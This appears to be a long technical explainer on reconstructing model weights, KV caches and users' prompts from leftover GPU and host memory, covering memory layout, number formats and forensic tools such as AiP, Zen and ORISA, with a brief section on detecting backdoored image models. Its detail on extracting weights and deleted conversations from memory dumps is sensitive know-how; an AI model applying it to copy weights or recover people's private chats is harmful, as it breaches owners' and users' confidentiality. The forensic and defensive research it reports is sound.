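# Reconstructing model weights, prompts and activations from leftover GPU memory

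## What accelerator memory holds and what a dump shows

An accelerator is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which runs most machine learning. To run a model, a program copies the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, from the computer's main memory into the accelerator's memory. The program then copies in the user's input, such as a photograph or question, and the accelerator stores its intermediate results in the same memory. When the program ends or moves on to the next user, some of this data can remain until it is overwritten. Researchers have studied what a stranger could learn from this leftover data since at least 2013.

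A memory dump is a byte-for-byte copy of a region of memory, with no labels. To reconstruct a model or a conversation from it, someone has to work out which bytes belong together, in what order, and what kind of number each group encodes. How much they can recover depends first on what the accelerator stores and where.

### How a GPU arranges its memory

A GPU consists of compute units, each with an array of simple cores and its own small memory. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024), a study of leaks from that memory, lists 84 compute units for AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large graphics card, and 8 for Qualcomm's Adreno 740, a phone GPU.

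Every compute unit can access global memory, the accelerator's large main memory. On a separate graphics card, global memory is a set of chips on the card (VRAM), usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in data centers. A GPU inside a phone or laptop processor uses part of the device's system RAM instead.

Local memory is on the processor, inside each compute unit, and only threads that run together in one group can share it. It is much faster than global memory and much smaller, typically 16 to 64 KB per unit, so the whole Radeon card has only about 5 MB of it. Programs load values there when they are about to use them many times. "Local memory" is the OpenCL standard's term. The term in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, is "shared memory", and Apple's is "threadgroup memory".

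Registers are faster still and hold the values the cores are currently working on. TU Berlin's *Memory Management on GPU* lists about 256 KB of registers per compute unit, accessible in a single clock cycle. It also lists a cache of 6 to 50 MB that the hardware manages.

Work reaches the GPU as a series of short programs called kernels, such as one for each matrix multiplication. A GPU generally finishes one kernel before it starts the next, even when the two belong to different users. Local memory belongs to a kernel only while that kernel runs. The programming standards guarantee neither that its contents survive until the next kernel nor that they are erased.

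### What a machine learning job puts there

When a server runs a large language model, the weights and the KV cache fill most of global memory, according to *Oneiros* (2025), a paper on sharing GPU memory between models. The server loads the weights once, when the service starts, and they do not change after that. In *CloakLM*, a proposal for scrambling models in memory, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out that HBM then acts as a read-only store of the model for as long as the service runs.

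The KV cache grows with each token a language model processes. Tokens are words or pieces of words. To produce the next one, each layer of the model uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key vector and a value vector. Recomputing them at every step would waste time, so the server stores one pair per layer for every token processed so far, as *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) explains. The cache covers both the user's prompt and the model's reply, so it matters to anyone trying to recover either.

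Key and value vectors are one kind of activations, the intermediate values that a network computes for a particular input. Most activations are stored only briefly, because the software releases their memory once the next layer has used them. Input buffers hold data sent from the host computer, such as an image's pixel values or a prompt's token numbers. A training job also stores gradients, which it uses to update the weights.

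Local memory receives fragments of the same material, because a GPU library usually multiplies two large matrices by cutting them into tiles and loading a few tiles at a time. In the set-up that Sorensen and Khlaaf studied, roughly half of local memory held weights during each layer's multiplication and the other half held that layer's inputs. The card also receives data other than the model's. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's protected operating mode, lists kernel code, kernel arguments, launch settings and command queues alongside the user's data.

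The records needed to interpret the contents of accelerator memory are mostly kept in host memory, the ordinary memory of the computer that drives the accelerator. Frameworks such as PyTorch store the name, shape and address of each tensor (a multi-dimensional array of numbers) there. vLLM, a widely used open-source server for language models, also keeps the records for its KV cache there. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) describes a pool manager on the host that tracks which part of the cache belongs to which text. However, Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in their paper on *KVGuard*, a tool that checks such servers for memory errors, note that the server copies some of these records to the GPU before each kernel, because the kernel needs them to find its data. A dump of global memory may therefore include some of the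 records needed to interpret it.

### Why data stays behind

Freeing memory does not erase its contents. Operating systems have long ensured that a process reading a fresh page of ordinary memory finds zeros, but *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) observed that GPUs managed their own memory and offered no such guarantee. *CUDA Leaks* (2013) had already shown that, on the NVIDIA cards of its day, a second program could read back some or all of a first program's data, depending on how much memory it received. Vendors have since patched many leaks of this kind, according to the survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024). However, NVIDIA's *Memory Management* reference still says of the basic CUDA allocation call that "The memory is not cleared", so programmers cannot rely on getting zeros even where the driver supplies them.

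Whether anything wipes the memory depends on the vendor, the driver and the type of memory. NVIDIA's driver erases freed pages of global memory in its confidential-computing mode. AMD disclosed in its 2025 *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* that its Linux drivers had not cleared global memory sufficiently before kernel version 6.10. In local memory, Sorensen and Khlaaf found data left by other programs on some AMD, Apple and Qualcomm chips, but only zeros on the NVIDIA cards they tested.

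Clearing also takes time. *UMLoad* (2026), which concerns devices whose processor and GPU share one memory, attributes much of the allocation time to writing zeros. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *16GB cudaMalloc() on A10 (24GB) takes ~300-400ms after previous cudaFree*, a programmer reported that allocating 16 GB for a KV cache took 20 to 30 milliseconds the first time, but more than ten times as long right after the same memory was freed. Another participant attributed the delay to the driver scrubbing the freed memory. The delay disappeared when the programmer told CUDA to keep the memory in the program's own pool, which the programmer assumed avoided the scrub.

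Machine learning frameworks do the same thing by default. PyTorch asks the driver for large segments and cuts blocks out of them for individual tensors. When a tensor is no longer in use, PyTorch marks its block as free but keeps it for a later tensor of compatible size (Shi, Pezaros and Elkhatib, *xMem*, 2025). NVIDIA's monitoring tool still shows this unused memory as occupied (PyTorch, *CUDA semantics*). The memory goes back to the driver only when the program explicitly releases it or ends, or when the allocator runs short and gives up blocks it is not using. Until then, even a driver that zeroes every returned page will not clear this memory.

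Old data can also survive in the unused end of a memory block that holds new data. PyTorch rounds sizes up to multiples of 512 bytes, so a tensor of 1,300 bytes gets a block of 1,536, and the last 236 bytes keep their earlier contents. With large tensors, the unused space can reach 20 MB under the default settings.

vLLM, an open-source server for language models, reserves 90% of the GPU's memory by default, according to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*. *Tangram* (2025) notes that such servers have traditionally used all the memory left over after the weights for the KV cache. vLLM and SGLang, another open-source server, allocate that space as one large buffer at startup and divide it into small reusable blocks, typically of 16 tokens. When a request finishes, the servers do not wipe its completed blocks. Prefix caching, which vLLM turns on by default, keeps them available for later requests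 that open with the same text, until the server needs the space. Yamamoto and Matsuura remark that popular openings can stay cached indefinitely.

Programming errors in these servers show directly that reused blocks hold old data. In one vLLM bug that Cheong and colleagues describe, the server marked a block as loaded without loading it, and the model then read whatever the block had held before. Nine of the 29 bugs they collected from the patch histories of vLLM and SGLang involve reads of this kind. The servers read their own leftover data by accident, without an attacker, and the usual symptom was a subtly wrong answer rather than a crash.

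### Flat bytes and number formats

A dump is a long row of bytes with no markers for where one tensor ends and the next begins. If the copy follows the program's own addresses, each tensor's values are next to each other in a fixed order, but the dump doesn't include the tensor's shape, so 16 million values could form a square matrix or a long thin one. Jain and colleagues list what someone who captures raw memory from outside the serving software lacks: the framework's layout of its address space, the record of which tensor occupies which range, and the mapping from the program's addresses to physical pages. Without that mapping, a copy in physical order may have a tensor's pages out of sequence. They also argue that frameworks place weights in contiguous regions regular enough to make up for most of this missing information.

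PyTorch's *torch.empty* documents a function that returns a new tensor without writing anything into it, so the tensor contains whatever was already in that memory. The sample output is a grid of six numbers, including 28 and several around seven quintillion. In each of the three largest, the top two bytes are the codes for lower-case letters or a space, so these numbers are probably scraps of text that an earlier operation left in host memory and PyTorch printed as integers.

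The same problem arises with every byte in a dump, because the meaning depends on the format the reader assumes. Take four bytes that occur in a row, in hexadecimal notation 00 00 80 3F:

| Read as | Result |
|---|---|
| one 32-bit floating-point number | 1.0 |
| two bfloat16 numbers | 0.0 and 1.0 |
| two FP16 numbers | 0.0 and 1.875 |
| one 32-bit integer | 1,065,353,216 |
| four signed 8-bit integers | 0, 0, −128 and 63 |

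A floating-point number stores a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a mantissa that supplies the digits. Bfloat16 (BF16), which Yamamoto and Matsuura call the standard format for KV caches, has 1 sign bit S, 8 exponent bits E and 7 mantissa bits M, and its value for ordinary numbers is (−1)^S × 2^(E−127) × (1 + M/128). It has the range of a 32-bit floating-point number but far fewer digits. FP16, the other common 16-bit format, has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, so it is more precise over a narrower range. Most trained weights have absolute values between about 0.001 and 0.1, and in BF16 the upper byte of such a number is nearly always one of eight values. A long stretch of memory in which every second byte is one of those eight values is very probably a block of BF16 weights.

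Many models that run on personal computers use block quantization, which shrinks the weights further. The software divides the weights into small blocks and stores one scale for each block, plus a short integer for each weight. The test model in *LeftoverLocals* used one such format, q5_0. Each 22-byte block holds a 16-bit scale followed by 32 five-bit integers, with the top bit of every integer packed separately from the other four. To recover a weight, the software subtracts 16 from its integer and multiplies by the scale. Reading these bytes as ordinary 16-bit floats, or starting one byte too late, gives meaningless values. An error in one scale corrupts all 32 weights in its block.

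### The sizes for one model

Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model that Meta released in 2024, makes the quantities concrete. It has about 8 billion weights. At two bytes per value they take up

8.03 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 16 GB,

and in the q5_0 format about 5.5 GB.

The KV cache depends on a few numbers in the model's design. The model has 32 layers. Each stores a key and a value per token, and each of those consists of 8 parts, called heads, with 128 values apiece:

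32 layers × 2 × 8 heads × 128 values × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token.

Yamamoto and Matsuura give the dimensions of vLLM's buffer, in order, as keys or values, block, token, head and number. With one such buffer per layer, a 16-token block of this model takes up 2 MiB in 64 separate pieces of 32 KiB, one for the keys and one for the values in each layer. Anyone who wants to reassemble a conversation has to find the pieces and match them.

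A thousand tokens of English take up about 4 KB as plain text, but their KV cache takes 131 MB, more than thirty thousand times as much. The cache reaches 1 GiB at 8,192 tokens and 16 GiB at the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, slightly more than the weights. On a 24 GB card with vLLM's default setting, the weights leave about 5.5 GB, enough for about 42,000 tokens across all users before allowing for other activations. When the cache is full, new data overwrites old data, so a busy server erases leftover data much faster than an idle one.

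Local memory is much smaller. The Radeon card's 5 MB could hold about 40 tokens' worth of this cache, or 0.03% of the weights. Someone reading it sees only that much at a time, but almost every kernel puts new data there.

### Completeness, fidelity and usability

Claims to have "recovered" a model or a prompt can mean very different things, and three measures help to separate them. Completeness is the fraction of the target recovered, such as the fraction of a model's weights or of the tokens in a reply. Fidelity is how closely the recovered part matches the original, which can range from identical bits to small numerical differences to wrong words. Usability is whether a recovered model runs and gives sensible answers, or whether a person can make out recovered text or a recovered image.

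High scores on the first two do not guarantee the third. The table that turns token numbers into vectors takes up about 1 GB of Llama 3.1 8B, so a copy of the weights missing only that table is 93% complete but cannot process text. A copy with every byte present and correct still produces gibberish if the person rebuilding the model reads a square matrix by columns when the software wrote it by rows. A working copy also needs the tokenizer, the table that links token numbers to text, which normally stays in host memory.

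Errors in recovered data can be harmless, however. Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped single bits in the cached values of Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, in 2,400 trials. At 13 of the 16 bit positions in a BF16 number, the model still wrote coherent text, though the text often changed. Total breakdown came almost entirely from flips in the upper exponent bits, which can turn a small number into an enormous one. The results suggest that an error's position within a number can matter more than its presence, but the experiment changed only one bit at a time, and thousands of damaged values in a dump could do much more harm.

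### Residual and live memory

Live memory is data that a running program is still using when the memory is copied. Residual memory is data that remains readable after the program or request that wrote it has finished with it. The cached blocks of a completed conversation are residual even though the server is still running, and so is any data a finished kernel has left in local memory.

Several of the best-known results come from live systems rather than leftover data, including two that Jain and colleagues describe. Hermes reconstructed neural networks without loss from the data passing between a host computer and its GPU, and TunnelS copied the contents of HBM while the GPU went on serving its users. In both cases the weights were present in full, because the model could not have run without them. These results show what someone could rebuild from leftover data if none of it had been overwritten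 or erased. Real leftover data is less complete, to a degree that depends on what ran afterwards and whether the driver has cleared the space. The host's records of names, shapes and addresses may also be gone once the program ends, but someone who copies a running system's host memory as well as its GPU memory can still read them.

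## Forensic experiments that recover whole models from host and GPU memory images

A model is easiest to rebuild from a complete copy of both host and GPU memory, taken while the model is still running. The host copy contains the framework's records of every tensor, and the GPU copy contains the values those records point to. Two studies led from the Georgia Institute of Technology rebuilt working models from copies of a running system's memory, and anyone with less data is unlikely to do better.

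Forensic investigators have long recovered evidence from dumps of host memory, called memory images. Programs leave data structures there that a tool can follow from one object to the next. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* pointed out in 2016 that tools can't do this in GPU memory, because it holds no metadata about the pictures in it. Forensic tools for GPUs are still new. Bowen, Case and colleagues, for example, have examined NVIDIA's open-source driver modules as a basis for building them.

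*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents AiP, a tool that uses the host and GPU memory dumps together. The motivating example is a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. The car's model has kept learning since the car left the factory, so the manufacturer's copy no longer matches it, and any copy on the car's disk may be encrypted. An investigator who suspects a backdoor (a hidden flaw that makes the model misread any sign with a certain mark) therefore has to recover the model from the car's memory.

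### How AiP finds a model

In the experiments, a standard forensic tool copied the computer's entire host memory, and NVIDIA's debugger then copied the global memory of the model's program. AiP can look up an address from the host dump directly in the GPU dump, because the GPU dump records which of the program's addresses each region covers.

AiP starts in the host dump, where it follows the Linux kernel's list of running processes to the Python program that runs the model. There it finds Python's central runtime object, which leads to the garbage collector. The garbage collector tracks the objects in use so that it can clear away unused ones. AiP searches the tracked objects, nearly 400,000 in the largest case, for one that resembles a neural network. A type name such as "ResNet" is often enough to spot it, and AiP then checks the object's contents to confirm the match.

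The model object is the root of a tree whose branches are the layers and whose leaves are individual operations. AiP walks the tree and records each tensor's name, shape, number of elements and whether it is in host or GPU memory.

One layer shows what happens next. MobileNetV1 is a small image-recognition network that the researchers trained on traffic signs. Its first layer slides 32 small filters over a color image, each 3 pixels high, 3 pixels wide and 3 color channels deep, so the layer has

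3 × 3 × 3 × 32 = 864 weights.

The 864 weights, stored as 32-bit numbers, take up 3,456 bytes of global memory, the same as a 24 × 36 matrix. PyTorch stores them as 32 × 3 × 3 × 3, a different order from TensorFlow's.

A chain of small records in the host dump gives the right shape. One record gives the layer's type, a convolution, and points to another with the number of dimensions (four) and the shape, 3 × 3 × 3 × 32. That record points to a buffer record, which contains the GPU memory address where the weights begin.

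In TensorFlow, though, the Python model object does not lead all the way to this chain, so AiP has to search the program's heap, the part of host memory that holds most of its data, for tensor records matching the names and shapes collected earlier. For the first layer of MobileNetV1, the search found three candidates, with shapes 3 × 3 × 3 × 32, 3 × 3 × 3 × 1 and 1 × 1 × 32 × 8, and AiP kept the only one that fit.

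A program can leave behind records of tensors it no longer uses, and their shapes and sizes may look normal. AiP therefore checks whether a record's pointers lead to valid data and reads its reference count, the number of other objects still using it. A count of zero means the program has freed the tensor, even if nothing has overwritten it yet.

Finally, AiP compares each tensor's address with the regions of global memory in the GPU dump, since an address that is invalid in host memory may be valid on the GPU. AiP found three addresses for the example layer and rejected two because they pointed outside the GPU regions and belonged to records with a reference count of zero. It then read the 864 numbers at the remaining address.

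### Loading the model into a new program

The recovered weights are still of little use on their own, because the records around them refer to addresses in a program that no longer exists on the investigator's machine. Operating systems also place a program's data at new random addresses each time it runs. Oygenblik and colleagues call the solution rehosting.

AiP loads the old memory into a new program, follows the old pointers there and checks that each layer has the expected number of weights. It copies the 864 weights into an array of the right shape in NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays. TensorFlow converts the array into a tensor, and AiP attaches it to the corresponding layer of an empty model with the same structure. Because the weights pass through NumPy, AiP does not have to recreate TensorFlow's internal records, which differ between versions.

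AiP can also recover a model's input, such as an image's pixels. Frameworks store the input as a tensor, so AiP can find the tensor whose shape matches the input layer and output its contents. The researchers intended this for learning what input format the model expects, and they did not measure how reliably it recovers a user's data.

### Results on 30 models

The tests covered five network designs in three versions each of TensorFlow (2.2, 2.3 and 2.4) and PyTorch (1.6, 1.10 and 1.11), for a total of 30 combinations. Four of the networks classify images, and the fifth, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The models ran on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, in a computer with 16 GB of host memory. The researchers copied the memory 10 to 120 seconds after testing each model, while its program was still running.

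AiP recovered every layer and weight in all 30 cases. The table gives the range of recovery times across the three versions of each framework.

| Network | Weights, TensorFlow | Minutes, TensorFlow | Weights, PyTorch | Minutes, PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152 | 94.6 million | 159–355 | 60.3 million | 8–11 |
| MobileNetV1 | 21.4 million | 36–226 | 3.2 million | 1.5–1.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 6.5 million | 61–223 | 6.5 million | 6–7.5 |
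| VGG16 | 16.5 million | 17–248 | 16.5 million | 1.2–1.7 |
| LSTM | 2.8 million | 163–168 | 0.9 million | 2–6 |

The fastest recovery took 74 seconds and the slowest nearly six hours. Each rehosted model had the same test accuracy as the original to a tenth of a percentage point. For example, the original and rehosted ResNet152 models in TensorFlow both scored 97.3%.

There were probably fewer than 30 independent tests. Accuracy is identical across the three versions of each framework, which suggests that the researchers reused the same trained weights. If so, there were only ten distinct sets. They also report counts and accuracies rather than a byte-by-byte comparison. Still, AiP copies whole arrays and has no step that could introduce small errors, and reading even one layer from the wrong address would normally ruin a model's accuracy. Exact copies are therefore by far the most likely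 explanation.

To test recovery during training, the researchers trained MobileNetV2 and ResNet152 continuously and took ten snapshots of each, five minutes apart. During part of the run, 10% of the training images carried a backdoor. The backdoor's success rate rose from almost zero to about 98% for MobileNetV2 and 100% for ResNet152, and the recovered copies matched the live models' accuracy and backdoor success rate at every snapshot. Recovery worked even though the host and GPU dumps come from slightly different moments. Training usually overwrites weights in place, so the addresses in the host dump probably stayed valid while the numbers at those addresses changed.

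The recovered models also worked for backdoor detection, the researchers' intended use. Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector that needs access to a model's internals, flagged the right class in every poisoned model, with four false alarms on other classes. It took about an hour and a half per model. A detector that could only give the model images and observe its outputs took roughly 41 to 58 hours and found none of the backdoors. Recovering the model first takes up to six hours, in the slowest TensorFlow case, so using Neural Cleanse is still much faster.

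### Why TensorFlow was harder

AiP took much longer to recover models from TensorFlow than from PyTorch, and model size doesn't explain the difference. VGG16 has the same 16.5 million weights in both frameworks, yet AiP needed 95 seconds to recover it from PyTorch 1.10 and more than four hours from TensorFlow 2.3.

The difference comes from how each framework links its records. In PyTorch, AiP can follow pointers from the Python model object to each tensor's data, and everything it finds on the way belongs to the model. In TensorFlow, the link between the layer and its data is missing, so AiP has to search the heap and sort real tensors from false ones. On average, only 56% of the key data structures it found in TensorFlow were needed, against 100% in PyTorch. Timings also vary between TensorFlow versions, with VGG16 taking about four hours in version 2.3 but 17 minutes in version 2.4.

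The false candidates had a valid shape and number of elements but a broken pointer or a reference count of zero. In TensorFlow 2.4 there were about as many of them as GPU pointers to live data: 849 against 940 for ResNet152, 266 against 268 for MobileNetV2 and 16 against 14 for the LSTM. This is possibly because TensorFlow had created and freed an earlier set of tensors while setting up the model. Oygenblik and colleagues did not investigate where the false candidates came from, or whether the data they described was still in GPU memory.

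An investigator who wants the current model does not need these records, but someone who has only residual memory has only freed tensors to work with. AiP's filter would discard the material that person needs, so its 100% success rate does not show how much of a freed model can be recovered.

### The conditions behind the result

AiP's results depend on unusually favorable conditions. The weights were in live memory and therefore complete, and the researchers controlled the computer. The debugging feature that produced the GPU dump relies on a channel that CUDA opens when the program starts. Copying all of host memory normally requires full administrative rights. An investigator at a real crash would need to find the car's computer still powered on and obtain both dumps without disturbing it.

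Both dumps also have to be complete. With only the host dump, an investigator would learn the names, shapes and order of the layers but would not have the weights of a model on the GPU. The GPU dump alone would provide the weights but no records. Oygenblik and colleagues consider it impossible to tell where tensors start and end from GPU memory alone, a claim that other researchers have tested.

AiP also needs a description of the exact Linux kernel, and code written for each framework to find the model object. Supporting another version of TensorFlow or PyTorch took only three to five new data structure definitions, so the extra work is modest for popular frameworks. Renaming the layers would not hide a model, since the framework still needs shapes and pointers to run it. A company that rewrote the framework and GPU driver could defeat the tool. Hardware that blocks memory copying or encrypts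 memory would stop an investigator at an earlier stage, which Oygenblik and colleagues treat as a problem for memory forensics in general. Encrypting only the model file on disk does not prevent recovery, because the program has to decrypt the weights before it can use them.

The tested versions date from 2020 to 2022. An undated tutorial, *Memory Forensics on ML Processes*, outlines a similar recovery tool for PyTorch 2.0 but gives no results. In the appendix to their published code, Oygenblik and colleagues say they could not release the original memory dumps because of their size and restrictions on the test systems. They provide example dumps for two PyTorch models and estimate that repeating each main recovery experiment would take six days of work, two days of computing and 2 TB of storage.

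Most of AiP's work is finding the records, so the number of weights matters less than the number of records, and large language models have relatively few records. Llama 3.1 8B has about 85 times as many weights as ResNet152, whose 94.6 million weights take up about 380 MB. But Llama 3 8B consists of 291 tensors, fewer than a third of the 940 GPU pointers that AiP followed for ResNet152.

### When the weights are not enough

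AiP recovers weights, shapes and the order of the layers, but running the model also requires code that uses them. In the example layer, how far the filters move at each step can't be determined from the weights. MobileNetV1 moves them two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height of the image, but a layer that moved them one pixel at a time could have weights of the same shape.

For a standard convolution this is easy to solve, because the host records contain the settings and every framework includes the code. All five of AiP's test networks used standard layers. Many newer models contain layers that their developers wrote or took from a research paper, and someone who recovers such a layer's weights may have no code to run them. Converting the model to ONNX, a common file format for exchanging models between frameworks, does not help, because ONNX also needs a definition of every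 non-standard operation.

*Achieving Zen*, a paper by Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues presented at a security conference in February 2026, describes a tool for this problem called Zen. Zen recovers the model's code from host memory, then looks for a known, publicly available model that the unknown one is based on. This approach assumes that most companies adapt open-source models instead of building their own from scratch. To support this assumption, the paper cites a survey in which about 89% of participants relied heavily on open-source code.

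The main example is a drone's object-detection model. AiP's method recovered all 230 tensors and 9.3 million weights, but the model included a custom layer called Involution, which could not run without its code. A memory dump does not reveal the original Python source text, but it does contain a compiled version, called bytecode, in "code objects" that also record each function's arguments and variables. Zen found 59,054 functions in the drone's program, most of them from general-purpose libraries. It kept only the code that referred to the recovered model's layer types, plus any functions this code called, which left 342.

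Zen combines this code with the model's structure into a fingerprint and compares it with a library of fingerprints from known models. It works as follows:

1. Zen discards every known model that does not share at least one identical function with the unknown one.
2. It scores how similar the two models' structures are, based on the layers, their shapes and the connections between them.
3. It pairs up functions with similar arguments and variables, turns their bytecode back into approximate source code and compares the text. Comparing source code avoids false differences, because different versions of Python compile the same function into different bytecode.
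4. It combines the scores and picks the known model with the highest total.

Code counts for much more than structure in the total. The published scores fit a weighting of about one quarter for structure and three quarters for code. The drone's model scored 0.82 and 0.98 against YOLOv5, a popular object detector, and

0.25 × 0.82 + 0.75 × 0.98 = 0.94,

which matches the combined score that the researchers report. The values of the weights do not enter the comparison, so retraining a model on new data does not disguise it.

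Once Zen has a match, the investigator downloads the public model and sets it up. Zen then patches the model's code while the model is running. For the drone, it added nine classes (Python's templates for objects such as layers) and eight functions, and altered three others. With the recovered weights, the patched model scored 0.413 on a standard measure of detection accuracy, the same as the model on the drone.

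### Results on 21 models

The researchers tested Zen on seven well-known base models and two customized versions of each. Zen matched every customized model to the right base, and all 21 models ran afterwards. Only one of the 14 customized models, a version of YOLOv5 whose changes lay outside the network, could run through ONNX. The table shows five of the other 13.

| Customized model | Base model | Functions changed or added | Performance before and after |
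|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-HIC (the drone) | YOLOv5 | 11 of 342 (3.2%) | 0.413 and 0.413 |
| YOLOv8-SPD | YOLOv8 | 406 of 715 (56.8%) | 0.341 and 0.341 |
| MobileNetV3 | MobileNetV2 | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 82.2% and 82.2% |
| Llama 3 | Llama 2 | 20 of 27 (74.0%) | passed a check by hand |
| nanoGPT with LoRA | nanoGPT | 16 of 29 (55.1%) | loss of 3.22 and 3.21 |

The 83.3% figure, the highest in the study, is the share of the model's functions that differ from the base, and MobileNetV3 has only 18 functions. YOLOv8-SPD had a lower percentage but 27 times as many changes, so it was arguably the harder case.

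The Llama 3 recovery is the most relevant result for today's AI systems, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the image models. The researchers did not have the original training data, so they gave the recovered model 100 random text samples and judged by hand whether its output was reasonable and fit the context. They recorded the result as 100%. This shows that the model ran, but not that the copy was exact, because Yamamoto and Matsuura's bit-flip tests showed that an inexact copy can still produce coherent text. For nanoGPT, a small language model, the researchers measured loss, a score of how badly a model predicts text. The loss shifted by up to 0.02, which they attribute to resuming training after the recovery.

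It is also unclear whether the Llama weights came from host or GPU memory. The description of the experiments mentions only a host memory dump, but Oygenblik and colleagues' slides for the conference talk list both as input and credit the recovery of weights to earlier work, including AiP. Zen's results are therefore best read as evidence about recovering code and identifying models, and they add less to what AiP had already shown about reading weights from a GPU.

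The matching test was fairly easy in one respect, since the right base model was always in the library. Customized models scored 0.72 on average against their true base, compared with 0.16 for the neighboring wrong matches that the researchers averaged. The researchers do not report what happens when the base is missing, as it would be for a company that designed its own architecture and wrote its own code. Zen could still extract the company's Python code, but the investigator would have to work out the right libraries, versions and settings without a public model to supply them.

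In a separate case study, the researchers treated YOLOv10 as a suspected copy of YOLOv8, which it openly builds on. The models' structural similarity was only 0.34, but their code similarity was 0.92, and Zen identified YOLOv8 as the base. Memory also still contained module names from Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv8. The researchers suggest that a company could use such evidence to enforce a software license.

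Zen shares most of AiP's conditions, including a running system, an undamaged dump and a common framework on a known operating system. It also works only with Python programs. The researchers argue that the method would extend to software written in C++, but have not built a C++ version. Neither study tested a dedicated language model server such as vLLM or a model split across several GPUs.

### Recovering what the program had deleted

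*Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, a later study by Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues from the same laboratory, uses leftover data that AiP would have discarded. It describes ORISA, a tool built to recover conversations from phone apps that run a language model entirely on the device, after the user has deleted those conversations while the app was still open.

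The ten Android apps in the study all use llama.cpp, an open-source C++ program for running language models on ordinary devices. llama.cpp keeps a list of the conversation's token numbers and a KV cache. When a user deletes a chat, it drops its pointer to the cache but does not erase the data. ORISA scans the app's memory for a block with the expected header and size, then uses the token numbers and their positions to check that each part of the cache belongs to the conversation. ORISA takes the model from the phone's storage, so the study does not test weight recovery. The model file contains the tokenizer, so ORISA can convert the token numbers to text.

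The researchers ran 60 sessions with three small models, each limited to a context window of 256 or 512 tokens. The context window is the recent text that the model can take into account. They fed in more than 1,000 tokens of made-up project notes, deleted the chat and copied the app's memory. ORISA recovered all the tokens and cached values inside the window. It also recovered an average of 38% of the tokens and 33% of the cached values from older text that the model could no longer use. The share of older tokens recovered was 16% to 24% with the smaller window and 37% to 74% with the larger one.

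ORISA then loaded the recovered cache into a new session with a larger window, so an investigator could question the model about the deleted chat. On average, the original sessions had 27 of the 94 notes left in their window, while the rehosted models could list 46. In a separate test with a window large enough for the whole conversation, the original and rehosted sessions each answered 450 questions and had the same number of correct and incorrect answers of each type. Both invented answers to 26 questions about facts the researchers had never supplied, which is a reason to be cautious about using such answers as evidence.

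These chats were left over, but the app that wrote them was still running and had not yet reused the space. ORISA could also rely on llama.cpp's record formats and on a model file stored on the phone. According to *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), software for running language models locally on devices other than phones also leaves readable copies of users' prompts in host memory after answering them.

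## Experiments that find tensors in a GPU dump without metadata

AiP relies on host records, which someone with only a copy of the GPU's global memory doesn't have. Researchers disagree about whether the raw bytes can replace those records. Oygenblik and colleagues consider it impossible to find tensor boundaries from the raw bytes alone. In June 2026, Jain and colleagues called the missing metadata "effectively recoverable from the raw data itself" because serving software places weights in such a regular layout.

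Both statements can be true because the two teams make different assumptions about what the investigator knows. AiP has to work for a network that the investigator has never seen. If 32 MiB of that network's memory holds 16-bit weights, those 2^24 values fit 25 different combinations of rows and columns, and they could also be several smaller tensors or a stack of image filters. Someone who knows that the server runs Llama 3.1 8B can look up the shapes of all 291 tensors and only has to locate each one.

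Jain and colleagues gave their test attacker this knowledge, so their experiment does not show that an unknown architecture can be read from a dump. They argue that attackers can often learn the architecture in other ways, and cite studies that inferred it from kernel timing or host-GPU traffic. But those studies observed the program while it ran, whereas a dump shows only where the data ended up. Hermes, for example, captured the tensors as they crossed the bus one after another, along with their destination physical addresses.

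### Clues in the bytes

The number format is the easiest clue to use, because the repetitive upper bytes of BF16 weights stand out. GPU code in global memory is also easy to recognize. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan et al., 2026), a study of an attack that gives one program access to all of a GPU's memory, found that code has its own 2 MB pages and often ends in a long row of do-nothing instructions. The KV cache is harder to separate from the weights, since it often uses the same format. A second dump taken a little later would help, because the server keeps writing to the cache while the weights stay the same.

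Each weight matrix also has its own typical spread of values, so a sudden change in the standard deviation is a likely boundary between tensors. Within a matrix, some columns may have larger values than others. If the software stores the matrix row by row, that pattern repeats once per row, and the distance between repeats is the row length. This could reveal part of an unknown shape, but neither Oygenblik and colleagues nor Jain and colleagues report trying it.

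Sizes and order are more useful for language models, which consist of many identical layers. Serving software normally creates the layers in sequence. Jain and colleagues list the starting addresses of five consecutive layers under the default settings, and the addresses are evenly spaced. An observer who finds one layer can therefore predict where the next begins.

How well this works depends on whether a tensor's pages are contiguous in physical memory. A program uses virtual addresses, which the GPU translates into physical ones using a page table that lists the location of each block of memory, or page. NVIDIA's driver uses 2 MB pages for ordinary CUDA allocations. Bytes within a page are always in the program's order, but neighboring pages of one tensor can in principle be anywhere in physical memory.

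In practice, the pages are mostly contiguous in physical memory. Jain and colleagues found that contiguous physical pages backed 91.41% of the program's address space for Llama 3.1 8B and 95.57% for Qwen 3 14B, both running on vLLM. Some developers increase contiguity deliberately for speed. For example, the loader in *UMLoad* pads tensors and reorders them in the weight file so that they line up with 2 MiB boundaries and follow one another in physical memory, which reduces the number of page-table entries the GPU needs to find them.

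### One layer of Llama 3.1 8B

Each of the model's 32 layers has seven large matrices. Four belong to attention, the step in which the model compares tokens with one another, and three to the feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The size of a matrix is its number of rows times its number of columns times the bytes per value. For one of the feed-forward matrices in BF16,

14,336 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 117,440,512 bytes = 112 MiB.

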